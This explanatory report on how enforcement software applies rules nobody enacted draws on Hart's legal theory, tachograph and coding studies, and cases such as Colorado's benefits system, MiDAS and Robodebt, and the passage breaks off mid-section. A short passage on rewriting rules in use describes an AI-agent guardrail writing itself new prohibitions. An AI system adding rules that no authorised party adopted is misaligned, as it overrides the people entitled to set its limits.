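# How Rule-Enforcing Software That Modifies Itself Comes to Create New Rules

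## What does it mean for rule-enforcing software to create a rule?

Rule-enforcing software is meant to apply rules made by people, such as a legislature, a company or a user. Welfare agencies use it to decide benefit claims, cities use it to issue fines, and online platforms use it to take down posts. A more recent kind, the guardrail, allows or refuses actions proposed by an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision). Rule-enforcing software can end up applying rules that nobody with the power to make rules ever adopted, even without anything an engineer would call a breakdown.

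A rule is a general condition paired with a decision, and it applies to every case that meets the condition. "Fine any car that stands in a bay without a ticket" is a rule, whereas "fine this car" is only a decision. The scope of a rule is the set of cases that meet its condition, and the scope of a system is the set of cases it decides itself. If a city has a broad rule about cars on pavements but sends every such case to a warden, the rule has a wide scope, but those cases are outside the software's scope.

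Authorised rules are those adopted by whoever has the power to make rules. Operating rules describe what the system actually does. Between the two there is usually a specification, a text or formal description of what the system is supposed to do. For example, a council adopts a by-law, a contractor writes a specification from it, and a programmer writes code from the specification. The meaning can change slightly at each step. An unenacted rule is an operating rule that no authorised rule-maker adopted.

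### Who may change a rule

The phrase "the power to make rules" covers two kinds of rules that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). Primary rules set out what people must or must not do. Secondary rules set out who may introduce, change, or abolish primary rules, or settle whether someone has broken them.

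Hart reached the distinction by imagining a community that lives by primary rules alone. Its members have no way to settle doubts about what the rules are, change a rule deliberately, or get a final decision on whether someone broke one. A different kind of secondary rule remedies each defect. A rule of recognition identifies which rules count, such as those written on a bronze tablet or enacted by the legislature. Rules of change empower someone to make new rules and repeal old ones. Rules of adjudication empower someone to decide whether a person broke a rule on a particular occasion.

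Enforcement software receives primary rules to apply. It does not normally receive the power to make or change rules, which a rule of change confers, so any rule it makes is unauthorized in that sense. Adjudication is less clear-cut, because a city that lets software issue fines has given it at least the initial determination that a driver broke the by-law. Hart pointed out that if courts can authoritatively determine that someone has broken a rule, people cannot help treating their judgments as determinations of what the rules are, so the judgments become a source of law. He thought it a poor source, since the reader has to infer a general rule from scattered decisions. Drivers make the same kind of inference when they work out from their fines which bays are safe to park in.

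Courts also make rules all the time, and nobody calls it a malfunction. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a later chapter of the same book, Hart wrote that courts at the margin of rules "perform a rule-producing function", which he compared to the rule-making that a legislature delegates to an administrative body. Those who fill a gap in the rules don't usurp authority if a secondary rule, or at least settled acceptance, supports their doing so, as it does for courts. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems mix individual decisions with rule-making but follow the procedural safeguards of neither.

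### A test for an unenacted rule

For a case x, let A(x) be the decision that the authorised rules give, or "undecided" if they give none. Let G_t(x) be the decision that the system gives at time t, or "undecided" if it leaves the case to someone else. The test compares A(x) with G_t(x).

- If A(x) is undecided and G_t decides x by a general pattern, the system has filled a gap.
- If A(x) is decided and G_t gives a different decision by a general pattern, the system has contradicted the rules.
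- If G_t departs from A(x) with no general pattern, the system has made an error, and there is no new rule.

The legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin formally defined a normative gap. In the legal philosopher Jorge Luis Rodríguez's simplified version of their definition, a case is a gap when the system of norms assigns it none of the available solutions. This is the same condition as A(x) = "undecided".

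An invented city has a parking by-law for cars and vans. It sets a fine for parking in a bay without a ticket and another for staying over two hours, and it exempts vehicles that display a disabled person's badge from both. It doesn't mention motorcycles. Cameras record 900 parked cars and vans and 100 parked motorcycles, so the by-law settles 900 cases and leaves 100 open. The old version of the parking software applies the by-law correctly to the 900 and passes every motorcycle to a clerk.

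After an update, engineers run the new version on the same 1,000 cases, and it decides all of them. Of the motorcycles, it fines only those that stay over two hours. It also checks for badges by looking up the number plate in a register, where the old version looked for a badge behind the windscreen. In 20 of the 900 cases, a badge holder has come in a hired or borrowed car, and the new version fines all 20.

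| Measure | Cases | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | 100 | all of the 100 cases the by-law leaves open |
| Contradiction | 20 | 2.2% of the 900 cases the by-law decides |
| Growth in the system's scope | 100 (from 900 to 1,000) | 11.1% more than the old version decided |

The number of gaps filled equals the growth in scope only because the old version sent every motorcycle to the clerk. If the old version had already decided 60 of them, the update would have increased the system's scope by 40, but the system would still fill 100 gaps. The 20 contradictions don't increase scope, because the old version decided those cases too. Each is a regression, which is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

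An auditor who checks the new version against the by-law will find that the two agree in 880 of 900 cases, or 97.8%. This figure leaves out the motorcycles, because the by-law gives no right answer for them. A system can therefore score very well on accuracy while applying a new rule to an entire class of vehicle. Ten small updates, each turning two more badge holders' cases into fines, could have produced the same 20 fines, and quite possibly nobody would have noticed any one of them. This is drift, cumulative change in a system's decisions over time, whether or not anyone notices the individual steps.

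The test depends mostly on the words "general pattern". If the 20 wrong fines had come from a camera occasionally misreading number plates, they would be errors, and there would be no rule to state. But these fines share a condition (a badge holder in a car that the register does not link to the badge), and we can use it to predict what the software will do to the next such driver. A long enough condition, such as a list of 20 number plates, can fit any 20 cases, so a pattern counts only if it also holds for cases that nobody used to find it. The test does not require intention, so a bug that fines every badge holder in a hired car is a rule even if no programmer meant it.

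In Hart's comparison from sport, giving a game an official scorer makes the scorer's rulings final, but the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer can still misapply it. In a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer announces, so it cannot be wrong. In the notation above, this means that A(x) equals G_t(x) by definition. Anyone who treats the software's output as settling what the by-law requires is treating the by-law this way, and can no longer find a contradiction between the two.

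Hart allowed that a game survives isolated bad rulings, but thought that if they became frequent and the players accepted them, the game would at some point have changed. He did not say how frequent they would have to be. The test used here is stricter in one respect, because a pattern of bad rulings is enough even if they are rare. Twenty wrong fines in a thousand would be too few to change a game on Hart's account, but a badge holder in a hired car has still lost the exemption completely.

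Two other kinds of doubt can look like gaps in the rules. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) analyses Alchourrón and Bulygin's distinction between gaps of knowledge, where someone lacks the facts, and gaps of recognition, where a concept is vague. The parking software faces a gap of knowledge when glare hides the windscreen. The by-law still covers the case, but the camera cannot supply the fact on which the answer depends. Software that treats every hidden badge as a missing badge therefore adds a rule about evidence rather than filling a gap in the by-law, and that rule contradicts the by-law's text wherever a badge was in fact on display.

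One might still doubt that an operating rule is really a rule. Hart described an observer who watches a traffic light and records only that cars tend to stop when it turns red. The observer can make good predictions but misses that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. Operating rules are regularities of the kind this observer records. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) reports a related doubt from the legal theorist Roger Brownsword, who holds that technology which removes a choice altogether, such as a golf cart that cannot leave its path, no longer guides anyone by norms and only determines what is possible.

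The doubt has some merit, so this report defines a rule as just a condition and a decision, which avoids having to settle the question. In practice, people tend to supply the attitude that the software lacks. When a clerk answers a complaint with "your badge has to be registered to the car", a regularity in the software's output has become a standard that an official uses to justify a fine, even though the council never voted on it.

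### Three routes to a new rule

Comparing A and G_t can show that an unenacted rule exists, but not which of three routes produced it.

Coding is the oldest route. Someone who turns a text into a program settles points that the text left open or alters points that it settled. Citron held that programmers do this routinely, which gives them vast discretion over policy that no one can effectively review. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* calls design choices "invisible policymaking" when they determine outcomes across many cases without the public notice and comment that American administrative law requires. It suggests that some of these choices may need to go through formal rule-making. On this route, G differs from A from the first day and does not change until a person edits the code.

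Another route is learning from data, where nobody writes the condition down. Engineers supply past decisions, and a training procedure adjusts the system's parameters until its outputs resemble them. If the clerk in the invented city had usually fined motorcycles after two hours, a system that learned from the clerk's files could well arrive at the two-hour rule, even though no line of its code mentions motorcycles. Ződi and Bódig borrow a roughly parallel distinction from the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, between code-driven law, which puts norms and policies into computer code, and data-driven law, which predicts legal judgments.

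The last route is rewriting rules in use, where the system itself edits the rules it will apply later. For example, a guardrail might wrongly allow an action and then write itself a new prohibition. In Hart's terms, the software is doing what a rule of change would empower someone to do. An operator may have given it that power on purpose, in which case the question is how far the permission extends.

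Self-modification means a change that a system makes, while in use, to the rules, memory, code or learned parameters that determine its later decisions. A system modifies itself when it rewrites its own rules in use, but not when people code them. A model that engineers train once on data and then freeze does not modify itself, whereas one that keeps learning from new cases after its release does. If the system's earlier decisions shape the new data it learns from, this creates a feedback loop.

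The parking update could have arrived by any of these routes and the table would look the same, but the route affects how the city could trace the update. A contractor who changed the badge check can explain the change and undo it. If the system retrained itself overnight, there may be nobody who knows that it changed.

### Scope creep, function creep and instruction creep

Larson and Larson (2009), in *Top five causes of scope creep ... and what to do about them*, define scope creep, a project management term, as the addition of features, requirements or work that nobody authorised, so an approved expansion does not count. In their example, a developer who is ahead of schedule adds a link to the company's general ledger to save a colleague hours of work. The project manager agrees, and the sponsor is no longer involved. The job takes longer than expected, and the main system goes live with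 faults that the developer ran out of time to find. Larson and Larson also observe that when the agreed scope is ambiguous, the team tends to fill the gaps by building what it thinks is right.

Scope creep is growth in the scope or purpose of a system already in use that no one has authorised. If the city council votes to let the software handle motorcycles, the growth from 900 cases to 1,000 is no longer scope creep. But the council may still not have enacted the two-hour rule for motorcycles, because letting the software decide those cases doesn't settle how it should decide them.

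Function creep usually means the expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The change is imperceptible because each new use looks like a little more of the same when it is in fact a change in kind. Suppose the police start to use the city's parking records to work out where people spend the night. This can do serious harm, but every fine stays the same, so G_t(x) is unchanged for every x and the test above detects no new rule.

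In instruction creep, people keep adding rules, often to deal with rare cases, until there are too many for anyone to follow. This is the opposite case, because it changes A and not the software. Suppose a council responds to the motorcycle problem with a new clause, then adds others for sidecars, trailers, and sidecars with trailers. The council has enacted all of these clauses, but they make A(x) much harder to work out, so the software is harder to check against it.

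## Why does writing a rule as code already change it?

A by-law can leave a question unsettled for years, until a case that raises it comes before an official. Software that enforces the by-law has to return a result for every record it receives from a camera or an online form. If the legal text doesn't settle what that result should be, the programmer's code determines it, and even sending the record to a clerk is a choice somebody made when writing the code. A programmer who means only to copy a rule therefore also makes a few new ones, before the software has decided any real cases.

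Writing a rule as code can change it even when the rule is as clear-cut as a speed limit. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute, then asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement of the limit. Working independently, each programmer wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Although they all had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, their results ranged from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*

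The programs' results differed partly because some followed the letter of the law, with a ticket for every violation, while others followed its intent, with some tolerance for minor ones, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The programmers had no legal training, but that doesn't explain the whole result. An officer with a speed gun typically takes one reading and writes one ticket, so there was little need for a rule about how many offences to count in ten minutes of continuous speeding, but a sensor that produces hundreds of readings makes such a rule necessary.

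### What the programmer has to settle

In a hypothetical one-hour commute, the speed limit is 50 km/h and a sensor reads the car's speed every second. The car is over the limit for a total of 600 seconds, in three stretches, two of which are only 20 seconds apart. It never goes above 54 km/h.

| What the program counts as one violation | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading over the limit, one reading per second | 600 |
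| Each reading over the limit, one reading every ten seconds | about 60 |
| Each unbroken stretch over the limit | 3 |
| Each stretch, after joining stretches less than 30 seconds apart | 2 |
| Each trip with any speeding in it | 1 |
| Only readings at least 5 km/h over the limit | 0 |

Every row is a defensible reading of "do not exceed 50 km/h". The top two differ only in the unit of measurement. Fines become proportional to the sampling rate, although no council voted for this, so a driver who passes the faster sensor pays ten times as much for the same driving.

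The middle rows depend on when one violation ends and the next begins. A real example is the European Union's Regulation 561/2006, which limits how long lorry and bus drivers may drive. A device in the vehicle, the tachograph, records their activity, and software checks the records. Article 6.1 caps daily driving time at nine hours, extendable to ten at most twice a week. The regulation defines a week as Monday 00:00 to Sunday 24:00, but "daily" driving time runs from one rest period to the next, so it can start in one week and end in the next.

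Suppose a driver has already used both of the week's ten-hour extensions and then starts another ten-hour drive on Sunday evening, finishing on Monday morning. The drive is an illegal third extension if it counts towards the old week, but a legal first extension if it counts towards the new one. The regulation doesn't specify which week applies. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a paper on law and computation, reports that different tachograph readers assign such drives to different weeks and so "implement different laws". Some readers let the user choose the week, or select whichever allocation gives the smallest fine.

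Rounding is less visible. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, translate Article 6.1 into a formal language, a mathematical notation in which every expression has exactly one meaning. Write w for a list of driving times and W(w) for "w is a properly formed week of daily driving periods". Their version then amounts to this:

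complies(w) = if W(w), then every entry of w is at most 10, and at most two entries are greater than 9.

For simplicity they count in whole hours, although they note that minutes would make more sense for this regulation. Someone who drives for 9 hours 40 minutes on three days of the same week breaks the rule, which allows only two days over nine hours. If the software rounds down to whole hours, it records three nine-hour days and no offence. Rounding to the nearest hour catches this driver but lets through another who drives for 10 hours 20 minutes, which is never legal.

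Programmers also have to decide how to handle missing data. Müller and Joosten (2023), in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, point out that a driver on the first day of the job has no earlier rest period on record. Since the regulation measures daily driving time from the end of a rest period, that driver strictly speaking has no daily driving time and so cannot exceed the limit. Any sensible programmer will fix this, probably by treating the first drive as if it came right after a rest, and almost nobody would object, but the programmer will still have made that decision.

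The weekly rest rules are a harder case. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, Borges and colleagues, 2018) describes schedules in which whether a week is legal depends on what the driver did an arbitrary number of weeks earlier, while tachograph records need only be kept for a year. Software that treats a week as legal when its records have been erased adds a rule about evidence, as the parking software does when it treats a badge it cannot detect as absent.

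The last choice is what the code does when no condition is met, and the formula above contains an example. In logic, an "if... then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. If the function receives a damaged record that includes a fifteen-hour day, the record is not a properly formed week, so W(w) is false and the function reports that the driver complied. Had the programmer joined the two parts with "and", every damaged record would have been an offence. Guintchev and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, not as working software, but in working software that one connective would decide whether every driver with a faulty device is treated as compliant or as an offender. Someone reading the code to check the nine- and ten-hour limits could easily miss it.

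Some of these choices are left to the customer. According to its manual, TachoScan, a tachograph-checking program from the software company Inelo, lets the user select an option for how long a daily rest must last before the program closes the daily driving period. Two haulage firms with the same program and the same records could therefore get different lists of offences if they chose different settings.

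### The same minutes, counted twice

Tachographs record activity second by second, but the rules on driving time are based on minutes. The seconds have to be converted into minutes, and the legislators themselves specified how in two technical requirements of Regulation 2016/799. Under Requirement 51, a minute between two minutes of driving counts as driving, whatever happened in it. Under Requirement 52, any other minute is labelled with the longest continuous activity within it, or the later one if two tie.

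Müller and Joosten write a driver's record as a string of letters, one for each minute, with d for driving, r for rest and w for other work. Here is a short invented record in that notation, first unchanged and then after Requirement 51 is applied.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Driving | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | d | r | d | r | r | d | 3 | 3 |
| After Requirement 51 | d | d | d | r | r | d | 4 | 2 |

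Minute 2 has driving on both sides, so it counts as driving. Minutes 4 and 5 still count as rest, because each is next to another minute of rest. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* gives a longer example. If a driver drives for an hour, stops for one minute and drives for another hour, the total counted as driving is 121 minutes. If the stop lasts two minutes, the total is 120.

In theory, a driver could exploit this by driving for one minute, stopping for two, driving for one more, and repeating the cycle 135 times. The record would then show 270 minutes of driving, which is exactly the four and a half hours that the regulation allows before a 45-minute break. The driver would have spent nine hours in stop-start traffic without a proper rest. The software applies the enacted text correctly, but it permits something the legislators probably never considered.

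The other problem is how tachographs keep time. Requirement 52 depends on when each minute starts, and the regulations prescribe Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which includes occasional leap seconds to stay in step with the Earth's rotation. According to *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, all tachographs instead used Unix time, a computing standard that ignores leap seconds, and the difference had grown to 27 seconds.

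The result can depend on when each minute starts. Suppose a lorry in a queue repeatedly moves for 30 seconds and stands for 30, with standing still logged as rest. If the minute begins 15 seconds before the lorry moves off, it contains 15 seconds of standing, 30 of moving and 15 of standing, so the longest continuous activity is driving. If the minute starts 27 seconds later, it contains 18 seconds of moving, 30 of standing and 12 of moving, so it is logged as rest. Over an hour in this queue, the first clock would record an hour of driving and the second would record an hour of rest, give or take a minute at the edges.

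*Le Nozze di Giustizia* describes a five-hour activity pattern designed to count entirely as rest in Unix time and entirely as driving in UTC. The paper acknowledges that the pattern is artificial, but also cites a finding that real recorded driving times differ by around 8% between the two clocks. In *To drive or not to drive*, Fernández-Duque, Joosten and colleagues (2021) likewise found the prescribed reading of tachograph data "highly sensitive to minor variations in input".

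Under the test for an unenacted rule, the clock counts as a contradiction and the Sunday-night drive as a gap. The devices use a different clock from the one specified in the regulations, and anyone with the second-by-second record could predict how the labels change. The manufacturers' choice of clock has therefore become part of the law on drivers' hours as drivers experience it.

A tachograph's age can also affect what it records, though in this case the law made the change. Woolfall's *every second counts* told transport operators that European legislation had changed how tachographs made after October 2011 record driving and other activities. Two drivers on the same road, one with an older tachograph and one with a newer one, could presumably have different recorded driving times.

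Jespersen and colleagues conclude that where the regulation is unclear, programmers rather than legislators decide what is legally correct. Several of them worked on a project funded by Formal Vindications, a company that develops legal software for road transport, so they had some interest in finding fault with the existing arrangements. But their examples hold up when checked against the text of the regulation. Guintchev and colleagues note that disputes over how to calculate these hours have also reached courts in Spain, France and Germany.

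### Clear text doesn't guarantee correct code

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether coders change rules only where the text leaves them no choice, using an excerpt from the United States Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy releases people from many of their debts, and the excerpt lists some exceptions: debts for fraud and similar wrongdoing, domestic support such as child maintenance, and certain education debts unless repayment would cause "undue hardship". American courts disagree about what undue hardship means and use two competing tests. The structure of the list is not in dispute. Each debt is assessed separately, so someone may keep owing child support while bankruptcy wipes out their medical bills.

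The study's participants were 19 computer scientists and six second- or third-year law students. They formed 15 teams: five computer scientists working alone, four pairs of computer scientists, and six pairs of one computer scientist and one law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that asks people about their situation and predicts whether the excerpt applies to them. The teams could look up anything on the internet, and all finished early.

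Only two of the 15 tools handled the three kinds of debt correctly and completely. The other 13 got the undisputed part wrong. One of the two came from the six teams with a law student and the other from the nine teams without one, and Escher and colleagues conclude that including a legal expert did not lower the rate of error. With so few teams, the study could hardly have detected a modest benefit, but it does show that adding a legal expert is not enough by itself, since five of the six teams with a law student still failed.

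The transcripts suggest how this happened. Computer scientists spent a median of about 7 minutes on online legal research, compared with about 31 minutes for law students. One pair of computer scientists read the excerpt as letting a fraudster escape every debt by taking out a student loan. They said this didn't seem right, but accepted it as what the text appeared to mean. In a mixed team, the law student explained that a "yes" to the first question settled the matter. That is a natural way to describe a single debt, but it works badly for a person who has three. Law students also tended to leave the testing to their partners. When one tool failed a test, the programmer ran it again with slightly different inputs, got no error, and declared the problem solved, and the law student agreed to submit the tool.

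The tools the participants built mostly overstated how strict the law is, and the participants did not recognise their errors. Escher and colleagues blame the divide between computer science and law. The computer scientists thought the law's meaning was in its words and that code could represent it directly. The law students saw code as an oversimplified version of legal practice, but they could not read the code to see what had been left out.

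These were students working for an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues warn against extending the results to companies with large budgets and long timelines. The researchers think the setting is closer to non-profit projects and legal hackathons, whose products sometimes reach the public. If such a tool stops after the first debt, it mistreats every debtor with several debts in the same way, and so applies a rule that was never enacted and that contradicts the statute.

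### Do trained lawyers write the same code?

Perhaps lawyers should write the code. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants separately translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act into Turnip, a programming language with built-in symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A coder first defines the basic terms, called atoms, such as "the purpose is research or study", then combines them into if-then rules.

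In the first week, the three coders worked on four exceptions to copyright infringement without contact. The second week began with a compulsory two-hour meeting where they agreed on key terms. They then separately coded three different sections of the Act. The researchers measured similarity as the number of items two coders shared, divided by the average number the two had written. The researchers then tidied up naming, tense and some faulty rule structures by hand and measured again.

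| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Before the meeting, no two coders had written the same rule. The meeting greatly increased agreement on vocabulary but barely increased agreement between the rules as submitted. Even after tidying, well under half of the rules matched.

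These figures can overstate how much the participants disagreed, because the program compared strings of text, and the same rule can be written in several ways. "If A or B, then C" can be one line or two, and the measure counts the two versions as different although they give the same result in every case. One participant used a single term for research or study where another used eight, covering lecturing, teaching and so on. That may be a difference in legal meaning or only in how much detail each person preferred. There were also just three participants, and they coded different sections in the second week than in the first, so we can't be confident that the meeting caused the improvement.

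Some of the differences, however, look substantive. One section gives the owner of copyright in certain works, "other than a computer program", an exclusive right over commercial rental. One participant wrote a single rule that grants the right if the work is not a computer program. Another wrote a general rule that grants the right and an exception that removes it for computer programs. Witt and colleagues treat both as technically valid.

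Yet by their own account of the logic, a rule applies only once all its conditions have been established. So if the software has no information about whether the work is a computer program, the single rule should not apply, while the general rule should grant the right. This is the missing-data problem again, this time produced by people with legal training working from the same sentence.

### When every breach is caught

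Code can also change a norm by applying it exactly. Editors on Wikipedia are supposed to sign their comments on discussion pages, but in practice people often forgot or didn't bother. R. Stuart Geiger recounts in *The Lives of Bots* that when a program called HagermanBot began adding the missing signatures, some editors objected to having comments signed for them, although they had always been supposed to sign. The bot's operator eventually gave them a way to opt out. The guideline hadn't changed, but the bot had removed the leeway in following it, which some editors had evidently come to regard as part of the arrangement.

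Speeding is similar. Police catch only a fraction of speeding drivers and usually ignore the first few miles per hour over the limit. In the 2013 experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, so a program with no tolerance would fine a driver who was trying to comply. Practical Ethics asks whether legislators pass such strict laws partly in the hope that not every violation comes to light. If so, they set the penalty expecting most violations to go unpunished, and enforcing the law every time multiplies the total punishment. Robohub reports that the programmers, when asked, said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, though one would have agreed if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

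The result of the test for an unenacted rule depends on which rules count as authorised. If A(x) is the decision that the written limit gives, software that tickets every reading over the limit always agrees with A(x), and the test finds no unenacted rule. If the authorised rules include the tolerance that police have long applied, the same software contradicts them thousands of times a day. The right reading depends on whether anyone with the power to make rules ever accepted the tolerance, and for most informal tolerances nobody has written that down. A programmer who is asked to "just implement the limit" therefore has to choose between the two readings, probably without knowing it.

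### Drafting the law and the code together

The "rules as code" movement has a reply to much of this. Witt and colleagues use the label for a range of projects that rethink how governments make rules. Some convert existing laws into code. Others promote co-drafting, which means writing the natural-language and machine-readable versions of a law side by side. Supporters of co-drafting argue that it reveals gaps while they are still easy to fix. A programmer who asks in 2025 which week the Sunday-night drive belongs to can only guess, but if someone had asked in 2005, the drafters could have added a sentence to settle it.

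The tachograph work supports this up to a point. Logicians found the gaps described above when they tried to write the regulation formally and got stuck. Coding is a good way to find gaps in a text if the coders are looking for them. The bankruptcy teams were not, and they wrote their code without addressing the problems. One pair noticed an absurd result and carried on. For co-drafting to work as intended, someone with the authority to change the draft has to treat the coder's confusion as a defect in it.

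Formal drafting can also hide a gap. Jespersen and colleagues propose a cleaner wording of Article 6.1, in which daily driving time must never exceed ten hours and may exceed nine at most twice per week. This removes an ambiguity between the general limit and its exception, but it still doesn't assign the Sunday-night drive to a week. The formula from Guintchev and colleagues has the same gap inside W(w), the condition that w is a proper week. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* concedes that some of its examples could have gone unnoticed even if the legislators had written the law in code.

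None of the three experiments tested co-drafting. All of them used laws already in force, so they show how much can go wrong when coders work from a finished text, but not how much would still go wrong if the coders had helped write it. The copyright study comes closest, since its two-hour meeting resembles a small part of co-drafting. Its results suggest that agreeing on definitions early is worthwhile but still leaves plenty of disagreement about rules.

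Jespersen and colleagues also raise the more radical option of making the algorithm itself the law. The text and the code could then never differ, for the same reason that the scorer in Hart's game of "scorer's discretion" is never wrong. They do not pursue it, partly because the law would become more rigid and only programmers could read it.

Giving the translation to a language model doesn't solve the problem either. A model asked to code Article 6.1 still has to put the Sunday-night drive in one week or the other, and the article gives it no more guidance than it gives a person. Two agencies that use the same model may well get the same answer, but only because they used the same model, so their agreement would not be evidence of what the legislators wanted.

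## How have government systems come to enforce rules nobody enacted?

When programmers at a benefits agency misread a statute, as students did with a bankruptcy statute in an experiment, people go without medical care or receive demands for money they don't owe. The five systems below, four American and one Australian, each applied a rule that nobody with the power to make it had properly adopted.

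People wrote or bought every rule that the five systems applied, and none of the systems rewrote itself. All five therefore belong to the coding route, although they differ a good deal in the extent to which anyone chose the result.

| System | Authorised rule | Rule the software applied |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's benefits system (one rule of more than 900) | Patients with breast or cervical cancer can get Medicaid without meeting certain income and asset limits | Refuse those patients if they exceed the limits |
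| MiDAS, Michigan | Penalise people who deliberately mislead the unemployment agency | Record fraud when a questionnaire goes unanswered |
| Robodebt, Australia | Assess a person's income fortnight by fortnight | Divide the year's income evenly, and treat any excess over reported income as undeclared |
| Arkansas's home-care algorithm | A nurse assesses how much help the person needs | A formula sets the hours |
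| Risk Classification Assessment, US immigration | Officers may detain or release | Never recommend release |

### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Colorado launched its Benefits Management System in September 2004 to decide who qualifies for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and other benefits. Its decision tables hold the rules, and a separate program, the rules engine, applies them to each applicant's details. A contractor built the engine, but state employees coded the tables. *Technological Due Process* reports that by April 2007 these employees had entered more than 900 incorrect rules.

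One rule refused Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Another excluded a child's relatives from Medicaid because the child already had it. The system denied food stamps to people with past drug problems, although Colorado law forbids such denials, and would not count a phone bill as a household expense. Some mistakes favoured applicants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who worked less than the required twenty hours a week. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) adds that staff had to ask applicants whether they were beggars, which no law required.

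The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system in 2005, found 175 separate defects in the Medicaid table alone, and partly blamed programmers who had misinterpreted the policy. Citron illustrates how this can happen with food stamps, which unemployed adults without children can get for only three months. The rule has six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others, so a programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

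The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The state auditor found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases it sampled. Not all of these errors came from wrong rules, since a clerk can also type in the wrong income, and applicants had no easy way to tell the cause. The food stamp error rate rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, compared with a national rate of 5.5%.

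The failure was so large that newspapers covered it, residents filed a class action, and the federal government pursued Colorado for over ten million dollars in overpaid food stamps. The individual rules are known because the state listed its corrections in the notes to each software release. Citron relies mainly on these notes, so her figure is mostly a count of rules that somebody had found and fixed, and there may well have been others. She suspects that invalid rules in a less catastrophic system could have stayed hidden.

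Colorado repaired the system and kept it. The federal health department's inspector general again found system and coding errors in the state's Medicaid decisions (OIG, 2019). Colorado replied that it had already corrected them and that the sample was too small. The state was still using the system in December 2025, according to *Reform the CBMS* (2025).

### Silence as proof of fraud

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, an automated system for handling claims and detecting fraud. Under state law, fraud meant deliberately misleading the agency. In the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that MiDAS sent people a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy in their records, and entered a finding of fraud by default if they did not answer within ten days.

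According to that account, the agency and its contractors had added a rule about evidence, as the parking software had done with hidden badges. Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is weak evidence of intent because the claimant may never have seen it. The discrepancy could also have been an employer's mistake.

MiDAS made roughly 48,000 fraud accusations, five times as many as the system before it, and a state review later found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, takes these figures from press articles. The review may not have covered every accusation, so the 93% rate can't safely be applied to all 48,000. Even so, an error rate near 93% is far too high to be explained by scattered mistakes. Michigan stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings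 in 2015, as complaints and lawsuits mounted.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only a figure for the year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed, the agency demanded the money back.

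In an invented example with simplified benefit rates, a casual warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She has no work for the other 13 fortnights, so she claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight and correctly reports that she earned nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $150.

| Per fortnight on benefit | True income | Averaged income |
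|---|---|---|
| Income used | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $175 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $425 |

The supposed debt comes to $5,525 over 13 fortnights, but she owes none of it. Another worker earns $1,000 every fortnight of the year and falsely reports no earnings in the 13 fortnights when he claims. His annual income is also $26,000, so the calculation gives the same $5,525, but he does owe it. A calculation based only on annual income cannot distinguish the two cases.

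If an employer gave the dates of a job, the system often averaged over those dates instead. That would have protected the warehouse worker if the dates were right, but a casual employee can remain listed as employed all year without getting a shift. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that around 53% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods in 2014. It also quotes a student who worked full time for half the year before stopping to study, and whose wages the agency spread over the whole year.

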